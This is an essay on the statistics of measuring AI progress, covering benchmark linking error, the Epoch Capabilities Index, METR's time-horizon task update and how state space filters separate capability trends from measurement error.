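Rapid progress can also make anchors less reliable by widening the gap between the models' average ability and the anchors' average difficulty. In the two-parameter model, anchors can change in discrimination as well as difficulty, and the resulting error grows with this gap. Suppose both kinds of change have a standard deviation of 0.25 and are uncorrelated. If the models are on average two logits above the anchors, the linking error is 2.2 times as large as it would be with changes in difficulty alone.

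An analyst can estimate linking error with a jackknife, which repeats the link leaving out one anchor at a time. In Robitzsch's simulations, the jackknife performed about as well as the best of the new formulas. But published linking errors do not always measure the same thing. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, found that the method PISA adopted in 2015 captures different kinds of uncertainty and model error from the earlier method and does not generalise it.

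### Whole benchmarks as items

Few long benchmark series have the item results that an item model needs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a coarser version that treats each benchmark as if it were an item. The authors come from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

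score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. This is the two-parameter model with a continuous score in place of a right or wrong answer. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models connect their benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They set the scale by fixing the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. The fit does not use release dates. On this scale, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

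A single ability scale explains many of the scores but not all. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between those in the same category. A single ability is therefore a reasonable summary, but a change in the mix of benchmarks could favour one developer.

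In the 2025 paper, the error bars for individual models show how far Ho and colleagues had to change one estimate to raise the fitting error by 5%. They are not confidence intervals, and they do not depend on the number of questions in each benchmark. The fit also gives equal weight to an error of a given size on any benchmark. For a score of 50% with one attempt per item, however, the total standard error is at least 5 points on Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, and 0.4 points on MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions.

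Using averages also makes the results depend on how the data are divided. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves and reported both scores, the benchmark would count twice in the fit without adding any data. Ho and colleagues recommend using item-level results to avoid this problem.

### Uncertainty in the Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same basic equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). A benchmark's slope strongly affects how much its score changes with capability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index takes a model's expected score from 25% to 72% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.

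The current version is Bayesian and reports 90% intervals. Each benchmark has a noise parameter *σ*_b, and the standard deviation of a score around its expected value *p* is

2*σ*_b √(*p*(1 − *p*))

For a benchmark of *n* independent items with one attempt each, the usual standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This matches the index's formula if *σ*_b is 1/(2√*n*), which is 0.05 for 100 items. The index instead estimates *σ*_b from how far the observed scores are from the predicted ones, without using *n*. Its prior for *σ*_b has a typical value of about 0.1, which would be right for only 25 items if item sampling and run noise were the only sources of scatter.

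Item sampling error therefore affects the index only indirectly. If a benchmark's items happen to be easy for all models, the fit assigns the benchmark a lower difficulty, which mostly cancels the effect. If the items happen to suit some models better than others, the differences add to *σ*_b, as do run noise, different testing methods and specialisation. So an analyst can't tell from a large *σ*_b whether adding more items would help.

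The fit also treats these deviations as independent between models. If two successive models from one developer both do unusually well on a benchmark, part of that advantage should cancel when the analyst compares them, but the index has no term for this covariance. A single difficulty per benchmark also doesn't allow for changes to the benchmark's items. LiveBench is one benchmark in the 2025 paper, although its questions rotate. If its later questions are harder, a fit that combines scores from several versions will underestimate the newer models.

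Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates uncertainty intervals for separate indices of mathematics and software engineering. It resamples each model's benchmark results and recalculates the model's ability ten times for each of about 1,000 sets of plausible benchmark parameters. The intervals therefore reflect which benchmarks a model took but do not directly measure the effect of drawing different questions within each benchmark.

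Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values have no uncertainty, and the intervals for all other models are relative to them. The 20-point gap is a convention, so it provides no evidence about the pace of progress. Epoch refits all models together when new results arrive, so an old model's value can change even if its own scores haven't. Anyone testing past forecasts should therefore use the values published at the time.

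### Stable rankings, unstable distances

Trends depend on the distances between models, which are harder to establish than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to the index on these grounds, comparing it to IQ, where equal intervals come from modelling assumptions and need not correspond to equal increases in ability.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) directly tested how much the anchors matter. Zhu fitted a similar scale to 4,605 scores from 782 AI models, then used it to measure how quickly the price of a given level of capability fell. Ten anchor benchmarks connected older and newer models. Zhu estimated the anchors' difficulties and slopes first and kept them fixed while fitting the rest, so any fault in the anchors affected the whole scale.

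On six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way, models from different periods performed differently even after accounting for overall ability. Training on the test questions could produce this pattern. Removing these six anchors barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998. But it reduced the estimated annual fall in log price by 0.40 under one treatment of measurement error and 0.51 under another, which are large changes compared with Zhu's main estimate of 0.51. Under a third treatment, the reduction was only 0.17, and its interval included zero.

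## A worked case: METR's time horizons before and after its task update

In January 2026, METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with Time Horizon 1.1 and published estimates from both versions for several models. The two task suites overlap heavily, so comparing the estimates shows how much a measured trend can depend on which items a benchmark contains.

### From task results to a time horizon

METR describes its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Version 1.0 of the suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research engineering problems. The other 66, called SWAA, are single steps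 of software work that take a person 30 seconds or less.

METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks it relied on researchers' estimates. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times. For each model, METR fits the curve

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *P* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 120 minutes and a *β* of 0.86 has a 77% chance on a 30-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

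The curve resembles a two-parameter item response model, but a task's difficulty comes from how long it takes humans instead of from AI results, and the slope varies by AI model instead of by task. Two tasks of the same length therefore count as equally hard, even if every AI model solves one and fails the other.

METR measures the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release dates. The slope gives the number of doublings per year. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

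Many of the tasks belong to families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. Results within a family are correlated, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The 66 SWAA tasks come from only five families, so they have far less influence than 66 unrelated tasks would.

### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

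METR calculates its intervals with a three-level bootstrap:

1. Draw task families at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each task drawn, draw from the model's attempts.
4. Recalculate the weights, refit the curve and record the horizon.
5. Repeat the process, 10,000 times in the 2025 paper, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

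Drawing whole families first accounts for related items. The result covers both item sampling error and run noise, but not mistakes in the human task lengths or in the shape of the curve.

The interval for a trend also depends on whether each bootstrap round uses the same sample of tasks for every model. Separate samples would lose the correlation between models' errors that comes from shared tasks. The 2025 paper implies a common sample, since Kwa and colleagues explain that sampling easy tasks raises every model's estimated horizon, so the errors are highly correlated and the slope is more certain than any single horizon. In its January note on limitations, METR likewise gives comparisons between models somewhat smaller error bars because model performance is correlated.

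METR's March 2026 review of its modelling describes the bootstrap differently, as done "independently for each LLM". The two accounts agree if METR fits each model separately to the same bootstrap sample, but conflict if it draws a new sample for each model. The paper's explanation makes a shared sample more likely for the trend interval, but the only way to confirm this is to check the resampling step in METR's public analysis code.

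Even with the same draw of tasks, the errors of models with very different horizons may cancel less than the paper suggests. Two models' success rates across tasks have an average correlation of about 0.73, but part of that comes from task length, which the curve already accounts for. A task is also most informative about a model whose horizon is close to the task's length. With a *β* of 0.86, a 3.5-minute task has only about 8% as much Fisher information for a model with a 320-minute horizon as for one with a 3.5-minute horizon. Old and new models may therefore depend on largely different tasks even in a fixed suite, which would affect the slope much as a rotating benchmark does.

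### What changed in January 2026

METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15, revised 53 and left 102 unchanged. Among the revised tasks, it changed only the definition of 27, only the human time of 13, and both for the other 13. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The table uses METR's January figures to show how the task update affected the trend and some models' estimated horizons. Horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

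| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

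The time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the trend line for models since 2023 became steeper.

The doubling time since 2019 barely changed. METR had not re-estimated the earliest models, so it kept their old values and combined them with the new ones. The GPT-4 models are nearer the middle of this longer series, and lowering the middle while raising the end bends the trend more than it changes the overall slope. METR did find that the new fit was slightly less linear.

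The additional long tasks made the estimates for the strongest models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4.4 times its estimated horizon under version 1.0 to 2.3 times under version 1.1. But people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

### Why an estimate inside the old interval proves little

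METR observes that the new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old interval, but it is only two days above the lower bound. The old estimate of 165 days lies outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days.

Neither comparison is right, because METR says its intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. Two estimates from largely the same tasks should differ by much less than those intervals allow, so a new estimate can fall inside the old interval and still be inconsistent with the old result.

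The overlap factor from the covariance formula, *m* / √(*n*ₛ *n*ₜ), gives a first idea of how much less. It is 102 / √(170 × 228) = 0.52 if only unchanged tasks count as shared, and 0.79 if the 53 revised tasks count too. This factor would be the correlation between the two estimates' errors if all tasks had equal influence and a model repeated its results exactly on the shared ones.

Expressed as rates, the doubling times since 2023 are 2.2 and 2.8 doublings a year, a gap of 0.58. The two intervals imply standard errors of about 0.28 and 0.29. The significance of the gap then depends on the overlap:

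| Tasks counted as shared | Overlap factor | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| Unchanged tasks | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2.1 |
| Unchanged and revised tasks | 0.79 | 0.19 | 3.1 |

An analyst who ignored the overlap would call the two trends compatible, but counting only the unchanged tasks as overlap puts the gap past the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

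The calculation probably overstates the overlap that matters. The suite still has 66 SWAA tasks, but METR found that dropping them all changes its results by less than 10%. Among the longer tasks, METR kept 89 of 104 and now has 162. If all the revisions were to these longer tasks, 36 of them remain unchanged. Counting only those 36 gives an overlap factor of 0.28 and a gap of 1.7 standard errors. Including the revised tasks gives 0.69 and 2.6 standard errors. Run noise and the slightly different sets of models behind the two trends would weaken the evidence further. The summary figures therefore suggest a real difference between the suites but don't establish it.

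### The change of software

METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. A change of software can create a level break. METR measured the effect of this change by running five models in both systems on the version 1.0 tasks.

OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria (49 to 171) and 78 minutes in Inspect (39 to 150). The two intervals almost coincide, but when METR compared o3's success rates task by task, it found a statistically significant advantage for Vivaria. It found the same for GPT-4o. The Vivaria and Inspect runs used the same tasks, so the paired comparison removed most of the item sampling error that made the intervals wide.

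Three models have results for all four combinations of tasks and software. Horizons are again in minutes:

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the old tasks in Vivaria, o3's horizon was about 10 times as long as GPT-4o's. Changing only the software raised this ratio to 13, changing only the tasks raised it to about 19, and changing both raised it to about 24. The last two ratios are rough because METR rounded GPT-4o's horizon to whole minutes. For this pair of models, most of the apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks.

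The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gives similar evidence. METR tested it on the new tasks with the old software, before OpenAI withdrew the model. Its horizon still fell by 35%, and the change of software cannot explain that drop.

### Resampling both suites together

A direct test of the two trends would draw the task families once and use the same draw for both suites:

1. List every family that appears in either suite, and draw from this list with replacement.
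2. Draw tasks within each family. A shared task enters both suites as often as it is drawn, and the old and new versions of a revised task go in together.
3. Draw the attempts separately for each suite, because METR ran the models again.
4. Refit every model that has results under both suites, calculate the two trend slopes and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat several thousand times to get an interval for the difference.

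If a draw contains many tasks that happen to suit recent models, both slopes rise and most of the effect cancels. Only the added, removed and revised tasks and the new runs can produce a difference. The method also accounts for the family weights and the greater influence of tasks near a model's horizon, which the overlap factor ignores. Using the same models on both sides of the comparison removes another source of disagreement.

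If the interval excluded zero, the difference would be unlikely to come from luck in drawing tasks from one population. It would be natural to conclude, as METR does, that the added tasks have a somewhat different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time would then estimate a different quantity from the old one, and averaging the two would make little sense. METR's January announcement doesn't include an interval for the difference, but METR has published data for both versions.

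### What the March 2026 review found

The bootstrap treats the curve and the task lengths as correct. METR reviewed both in March, after it found a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on *β*² had made the curves too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at one doubling every 131 days. All the January figures above include this mistake, so part of the growth they show is an artefact.

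The curve also depends heavily on very easy tasks. If a model fails a few tasks on which the curve predicts near-certain success, the fitted curve becomes shallower and the estimated horizon longer. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

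METR compared the standard curve with about ten alternatives by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. A version with the same slope, *β*, for every model predicted best, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

The human task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. A task's length is the same for every AI model, so any error in it affects all of them and does not average out as more models are added.

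METR estimated the effect by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to lengths with no noise. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The correction had little effect on the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5. If the correction is right, noise in the task lengths has exaggerated the recent acceleration.

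According to the review, the choice of tasks still matters more than any of these modelling decisions. It often produces an uncertainty of a factor of 2 in each direction.

### A joint item response model

METR fits each AI model separately and then fits a trend line to the results. Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* instead fits everything at once with a Bayesian item response model. Each task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes humans, plus a random deviation, so tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. A task's deviation is the same for every AI model, so the statistical model can account for the chance error that AI models share when they are tested on the same tasks.

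Assuming that ability rises linearly over time, Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months on the version 1.1 data, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This is about 131 days, the same as METR's figure for the trend since 2023. The agreement supports METR's calculation, but it cannot show whether different tasks would have given the same pace, since both analyses use the same suite. Moss also warns that the interval is too narrow because the model treats human task lengths as known.

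Moss then tried a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-shaped curve in place of the straight line. All four models scored about the same on a measure of predictive accuracy, but their forecasts differed. The average forecast date for a one-month horizon was September 2028 with the straight line and November 2027 with the quadratic.

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's paper, replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the alternatives would probably fit them badly. Moss refitted the models to all the data and found that the four shapes still scored within about three points of one another. All four fit poorly around the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the trajectory visibly bends.

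Moss and Kwa also disagreed about 80% horizons. Moss distinguished the horizon for a task of typical difficulty from the horizon for a random task of the same length. The random-task horizon is much shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it. Moss had argued that METR reported the typical-task horizon and overstated 80% horizons about tenfold. Kwa answered that METR's curve already includes both easy and hard tasks at each length, which brings it closer to the random-task horizon. Moss accepted that METR's method does not compute the typical-task horizon but doubted that it matches the random-task horizon either.

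Estimates of the 80% horizon still differ widely. For the latest model in Moss's data, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's estimates were about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The dispute affects the level of the series much more than its trend, and by Moss's calculation it shifts forecasts by no more than about a year.

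### Linking the two versions through seven models

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) regressed the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old one for seven models with horizons under both versions. If the update had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope would be 1 and the doubling time would not change. The estimated slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on the old scale therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, which roughly agrees with the change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days.

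Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model is responsible for the result, but the two GPT-4 versions together may be. METR's January table has horizons on both suites for seven models, and the same regression on those figures gives a slope of 1.26, or 1.03 without the two GPT-4 versions. For the other five models, all from 2025, the new suite's main effect was to lengthen the horizons, by an average of 23%, while their growth rate stayed about the same. Five models are too few to rule out a slope of 1.2, but the two sets of horizons in the January table differ mainly in how weak the older models appear. A forecaster who cares about the pace within 2025 has less reason to worry about the update than the headline doubling times suggest.

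Costa acknowledges that the regression treats the old horizons as free of error. This probably matters little, because the horizons span almost six doublings and each has a standard error of about half a doubling. A more serious weakness is that the interval is calculated from the scatter of seven points around a line as if their deviations were independent, although all seven models attempted the same 73 added tasks. A different set of added tasks would have moved several points together and could have changed the slope without increasing the scatter. The interval therefore omits part of the item sampling error that the paired bootstrap would include.

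With only seven models, the link between the old and new task suites is also weak. Costa calculates that the comparison had only a 63% chance of detecting a departure from 1 as large as the one observed. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models with the same spread of horizons.

The comparison is part of a wider audit of public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. Costa recorded 71 substantive quantitative results, 52 of which came from METR's version 1.1 programme. Costa cautions that shared tasks and fitting choices can correlate the errors in these 52 results, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend.

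### Where the series stands

In early September 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for its estimates, still used the version 1.1 suite. The last entry in its update log, from 8 May, adds an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon.

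To extend the series, METR will need longer tasks and therefore another version of the suite. To connect that version to the present one, it will need models that it can run on both, but older models become harder to run over time. When METR introduced version 1.1, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them under version 1.0, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others and partly because the oldest needed substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools.

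## When the data cannot tell trend from error

METR's two task suites probably differ in their mix of difficulty, which makes them harder to compare. But trend and error can be hard to separate even when every item is a fair draw from one population. More releases solve some of these problems, while others require results for individual items or an assumption that can't be tested using the scores.

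### A fixed item set leaves the level uncertain

Suppose that every model in a series answers the same 200 items, and that an item which is easy for one model is equally easy for the rest. Each score is then

*y*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *u* + run noise

where *u* is the luck of this item set. If we add 3 points to every capability and take 3 points off *u*, the expected scores stay exactly the same. Further releases therefore cannot show whether the set is easy. With Wang's difficulty model and scores near 50%, *u* has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the standard error of the level never falls below that, even after a hundred releases.

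The error *u* cancels when we subtract one release's score from the next, but it remains in the level of each score. The level matters for predicting when models will reach a threshold, such as a human score of 60%. If models gain 5 points per release, an error of 2.5 points in the level shifts the forecast by half a release.

Item results show how large *u* is likely to be, since its standard deviation follows from the spread of difficulties within the set, but they don't show its sign. To find the sign, a few of the models have to answer a second set of items. Another 200 items would cut the standard error of the level to 1.8 points, provided that the writers follow the same brief as before.

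### Batch luck that looks like a random walk

Rotation replaces this constant error with a moving one, which is harder to notice. In the earlier benchmark with three batches of items, the maintainers replace one batch at each release. Assume that *r* is 1, so there is no run noise and every batch is equally easy for all models. The error in a score is the average luck of the three current batches, and the change in the error is

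*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁ = (*u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₃) / 3

because the two batches that stay cancel. The next change is (*u*ₜ₊₁ − *u*ₜ₋₂) / 3 and the one after that is (*u*ₜ₊₂ − *u*ₜ₋₁) / 3. These three changes have no batch in common, so they are uncorrelated. The batch that entered at release *t* reappears only three releases later, when it leaves and its luck drops out of the score. The correlation between changes three releases apart is therefore −1/2.

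The changes in a random walk are also uncorrelated. The table compares the two patterns and adds the more realistic case in which *r* is 0.5 and part of the error is new at every release.

| Releases between the two changes | Random walk | Error, *r* = 1 | Error, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each batch has 100 items and scores are near 50%, batch luck alone produces changes with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. A random walk with changes of that size would produce the same pattern over the first four releases, because they include no pair of changes three releases apart. The scores from those four releases therefore cannot show how much of the movement is real. If the maintainers replace a sixth of the items each time, the same is true of the first seven releases.

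Longer series help slowly, because the standard error of an estimated correlation is roughly 1/√*N* for *N* changes. If all the movement were batch luck, the correlation would be −0.5, which is two standard errors from zero after 16 changes, or about five item lifetimes. If half the variance were real progress, the correlation would be −0.25. Reaching two standard errors would then take 64 changes, and few benchmarks last that long.

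The case of *r* = 0.5 is harder than it looks. Run noise leaves a clear negative correlation between neighbouring changes, but that correlation reveals only the error that is new each time. An analyst who estimates a single noise variance from the scores will remove much of this error and leave the batch luck in the trend. With 200 items per release and a third replaced each time, batch luck would look like true changes with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

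So the covariance has to come from the items. Pfeffermann similarly notes that survey analysts who lack the individual answers need strong extra assumptions to estimate the correlations between sampling errors. Item results give the covariance directly if the shared items are typical of the population. Separate scores for each batch would also work. If one model scores 47%, 50% and 56% on three batches, the spread cannot come from progress, because only one model took the test. The spread also includes run noise, which the analyst has to subtract, and the method assumes that the maintainers drew all the batches from one population.

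### Variance estimates of zero

Even an analyst who knows the error covariances has to estimate how much true capability varies between releases, and this is difficult with a short series.

In the earlier example, two models were tested on separate item sets, each score had a standard error of 3.5 points, and the average true change was zero. The errors alone give the difference between the scores a variance of 2 × 3.5² = 24.5. If the observed rise is 8 points, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance of the true change is 64 − 24.5 = 39.5, a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the observed rise is 4 points, 16 − 24.5 is negative, so the estimate is zero and the filter treats the two models as equally capable. When the real standard deviation is 4 points, the estimated standard deviation is zero 56% of the time and more than 8 points 14% of the time.

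Adding more releases doesn't solve this if true changes are small compared with the errors. Suppose twelve models take separate tests with a standard error of 3.5 points, and their true gains vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 1 point. The estimated variance of the gains would still be zero in more than 40% of such series. The filter would then produce a perfectly steady trend, with intervals that don't account for any variation in progress.

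Ecologists have studied the problem with much longer series. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, simulated one of the simplest state space models, in which an unseen quantity keeps 70% of its value at each step and gains a random change. The measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the random change had one of seven standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. For each of the seven, they generated 200 series of 100 observations, then estimated both standard deviations and the fraction kept at each step from the observations alone.

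In 29.6% of the series, the error in the estimated states was at least 50% larger than it would have been with the true parameter values. The worst cases occurred when measurement error far exceeded the true changes, which is when an analyst most needs a state space model. Many estimates of the measurement error were close to zero, so the fitted path followed the noisy observations almost exactly. Using series of 500 observations helped, but problems remained when the measurement error was at least five times the size of the true changes. A random walk, the usual choice for benchmarks, was easier to fit, but some estimates were still zero when the measurement error was ten times the size of the true changes.

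Auger-Méthé and colleagues first noticed the problem in polar bear data, when they tried to separate each bear's own movement from the drift of the sea ice beneath it. For three of the 15 bears, the model estimated the error in the ice data to be near zero, although these bears had used the same ice as the others. Their estimated travel distance, and so their estimated energy use, were near the top of the range.

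Fixing the measurement error at its true value reduced the share of badly affected series from 29.6% to 5.0%. For a benchmark, this supports the advice to calculate the error covariances from the items and hold them fixed. This approach assumes that the calculated error is complete. If an analyst overlooks that items come in families, the estimated variation in capability will include the missing error.

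Bayesian fitting can hide the problem. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues refitted their simulations with vague priors, the estimates no longer clustered at zero, but many were still biased. Plotting the likelihood over a range of variances is a better check. If the curve is flat or has two peaks, the series doesn't contain enough information to separate trend from error.

More data can also help. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite work on animal counts which found that repeating the count within each survey can help more than extending the series. For benchmarks, this means testing each model on a second item set, since rerunning it on the old one measures only run noise. An analyst can also estimate one variance for several benchmarks together, assuming that progress is equally uneven in all of them.

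### Intervals that leave out the uncertainty in the variances

Even when the estimated variance is neither zero nor absurd, analysts usually put it into the filter as if it were the true value, which makes the intervals too narrow. In *Bootstrap Approximation to Prediction MSE for State-Space Models with Estimated Parameters* (working paper 2004, journal version 2005), Pfeffermann and Tiller divide the expected squared error into filter uncertainty, which would remain even if the analyst knew every parameter, and parameter uncertainty, which comes from having to estimate the parameters. The filter's reported variance omits parameter uncertainty and also tends to misjudge filter uncertainty, because it uses estimated variances to calculate it.

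Their correction is a bootstrap:

1. Fit the model to the real scores and note the filter's reported variance, *P*.
2. Simulate many series of capabilities and scores from the fitted model.
3. Estimate the parameters again on each simulated series, using the same method as before.
4. Run the filter twice on each simulated series, once with the original estimates and once with the new ones. The average squared difference between the two results, *D*, estimates the parameter uncertainty.
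5. Average the variances that the filter reports with the new estimates, and call the result *P̄*.

The corrected variance is

2*P* − *P̄* + *D*

The first two terms correct the filter uncertainty. If re-estimating the parameters lowers the reported variance by 1 on average, *P* is probably about 1 too low. In the two-model example, *P* was 8.5. With made-up values of 7.5 for *P̄* and 2 for *D*, the corrected variance would be 11.5, and the standard error would rise from 2.9 to 3.4 points.

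With *n* observations, the bias of the uncorrected variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and the bias remaining after the correction shrinks faster. Pfeffermann and Tiller tested the method on a model of US employment with 18 unknown parameters and 84 observations, where 500 simulated series were enough to remove the bias. Earlier corrections assumed normally distributed parameter estimates, but in simulations of a random walk with noise, 40 observations long, the logarithm of the estimated variance was strongly skewed, with a long tail towards zero.

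To reproduce the overlap in a rotating benchmark, the analyst should draw each batch's random error once and use it in every release that contains the batch. A simulated random walk may also end up far from the real series, so *State space time series modelling of the Dutch Labour Force Survey* adjusts the simulated paths to follow the pattern of the observed data. It also describes an alternative bootstrap, by Rodriguez and Ruiz, that applies each new set of parameters to the original scores. In the Dutch version, every round re-estimates the correlation between survey errors as well as the variances. A benchmark analyst who is unsure about *r* could do the same.

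The bootstrap assumes that the fitted model is roughly right, so it can't correct a variance estimate of zero. Series simulated from that estimate would contain no true variation. The variances re-estimated from them could only be zero or larger, so *P̄* would be at least as large as *P*, and the correction would lower the filter uncertainty when it should raise it. With ten or twelve releases, it is safer to take a Bayesian approach and average the results over a range of plausible variances, though in a series that short the choice of range will largely determine the width of the interval.

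### Little information near 0% and 100%

When a score approaches the floor or ceiling of a benchmark, the filter relies more on its own prediction. Suppose that the prediction for the next model has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logit scale, and that the model answers 200 items once each. The weight on the new score then depends on how high it is:

| Score | Standard error (logits) | Weight on the new score |
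|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 98% | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 0.71 | 0.15 |

At 99% accuracy, the estimate puts about 85% of its weight on the prediction. If the transition equation includes steady growth, the estimates will keep growing steadily regardless of the newest models' actual ability. An improvement of half a logit adds about 24 correct answers at 50% accuracy, but fewer than two at 98%. The normal approximation behind these figures is poor near 100%, but a more exact calculation would still be limited by how little information the answers contain.

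Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can also keep the true ceiling below 100%, and that guessing can keep scores above 0%. Suppose a model scores 94% on a benchmark where 5% of the items have wrong answer keys. Its logit is 2.8 if the analyst ignores the faulty items, but 4.5 if the score is measured against a ceiling of 95%. A mistake about a few items can therefore look like several releases of progress.

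Scores near the floor cause a similar problem. In Ho and colleagues' data, few models performed well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most scores lay on the flat part of the curve. The researchers think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result.

The best remedy is to add harder items while current models still fail a substantial share of the old ones. Some models will then have informative scores on both sets, so an item response model can link the two. The link assumes that both sets measure the same ability. If the new items depend on a different skill, the link will be precise but misleading.

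### Sudden jumps

A filter also depends on an assumption about how abruptly capability can change. The earlier filter is set for true changes with a standard deviation of 1 point and scores with a standard error of 3.5, so it gives each new score a weight of about 0.25. Suppose that capability jumps by 12 points and stays there. On average, the estimate rises by 3 points at the first release after the jump and by a total of only 8.2 points after four releases. Smoothing would spread the jump both forward and backward in time, so progress would seem to begin before it did.

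If the analyst expects changes of 4 points instead, the weight is 0.66, and the estimate rises by 8 points immediately and by a total of 10.6 after two releases. But a filter that responds faster to real changes also responds more to noise. When capability doesn't change, this filter's estimates vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 1.3 for the slower filter.

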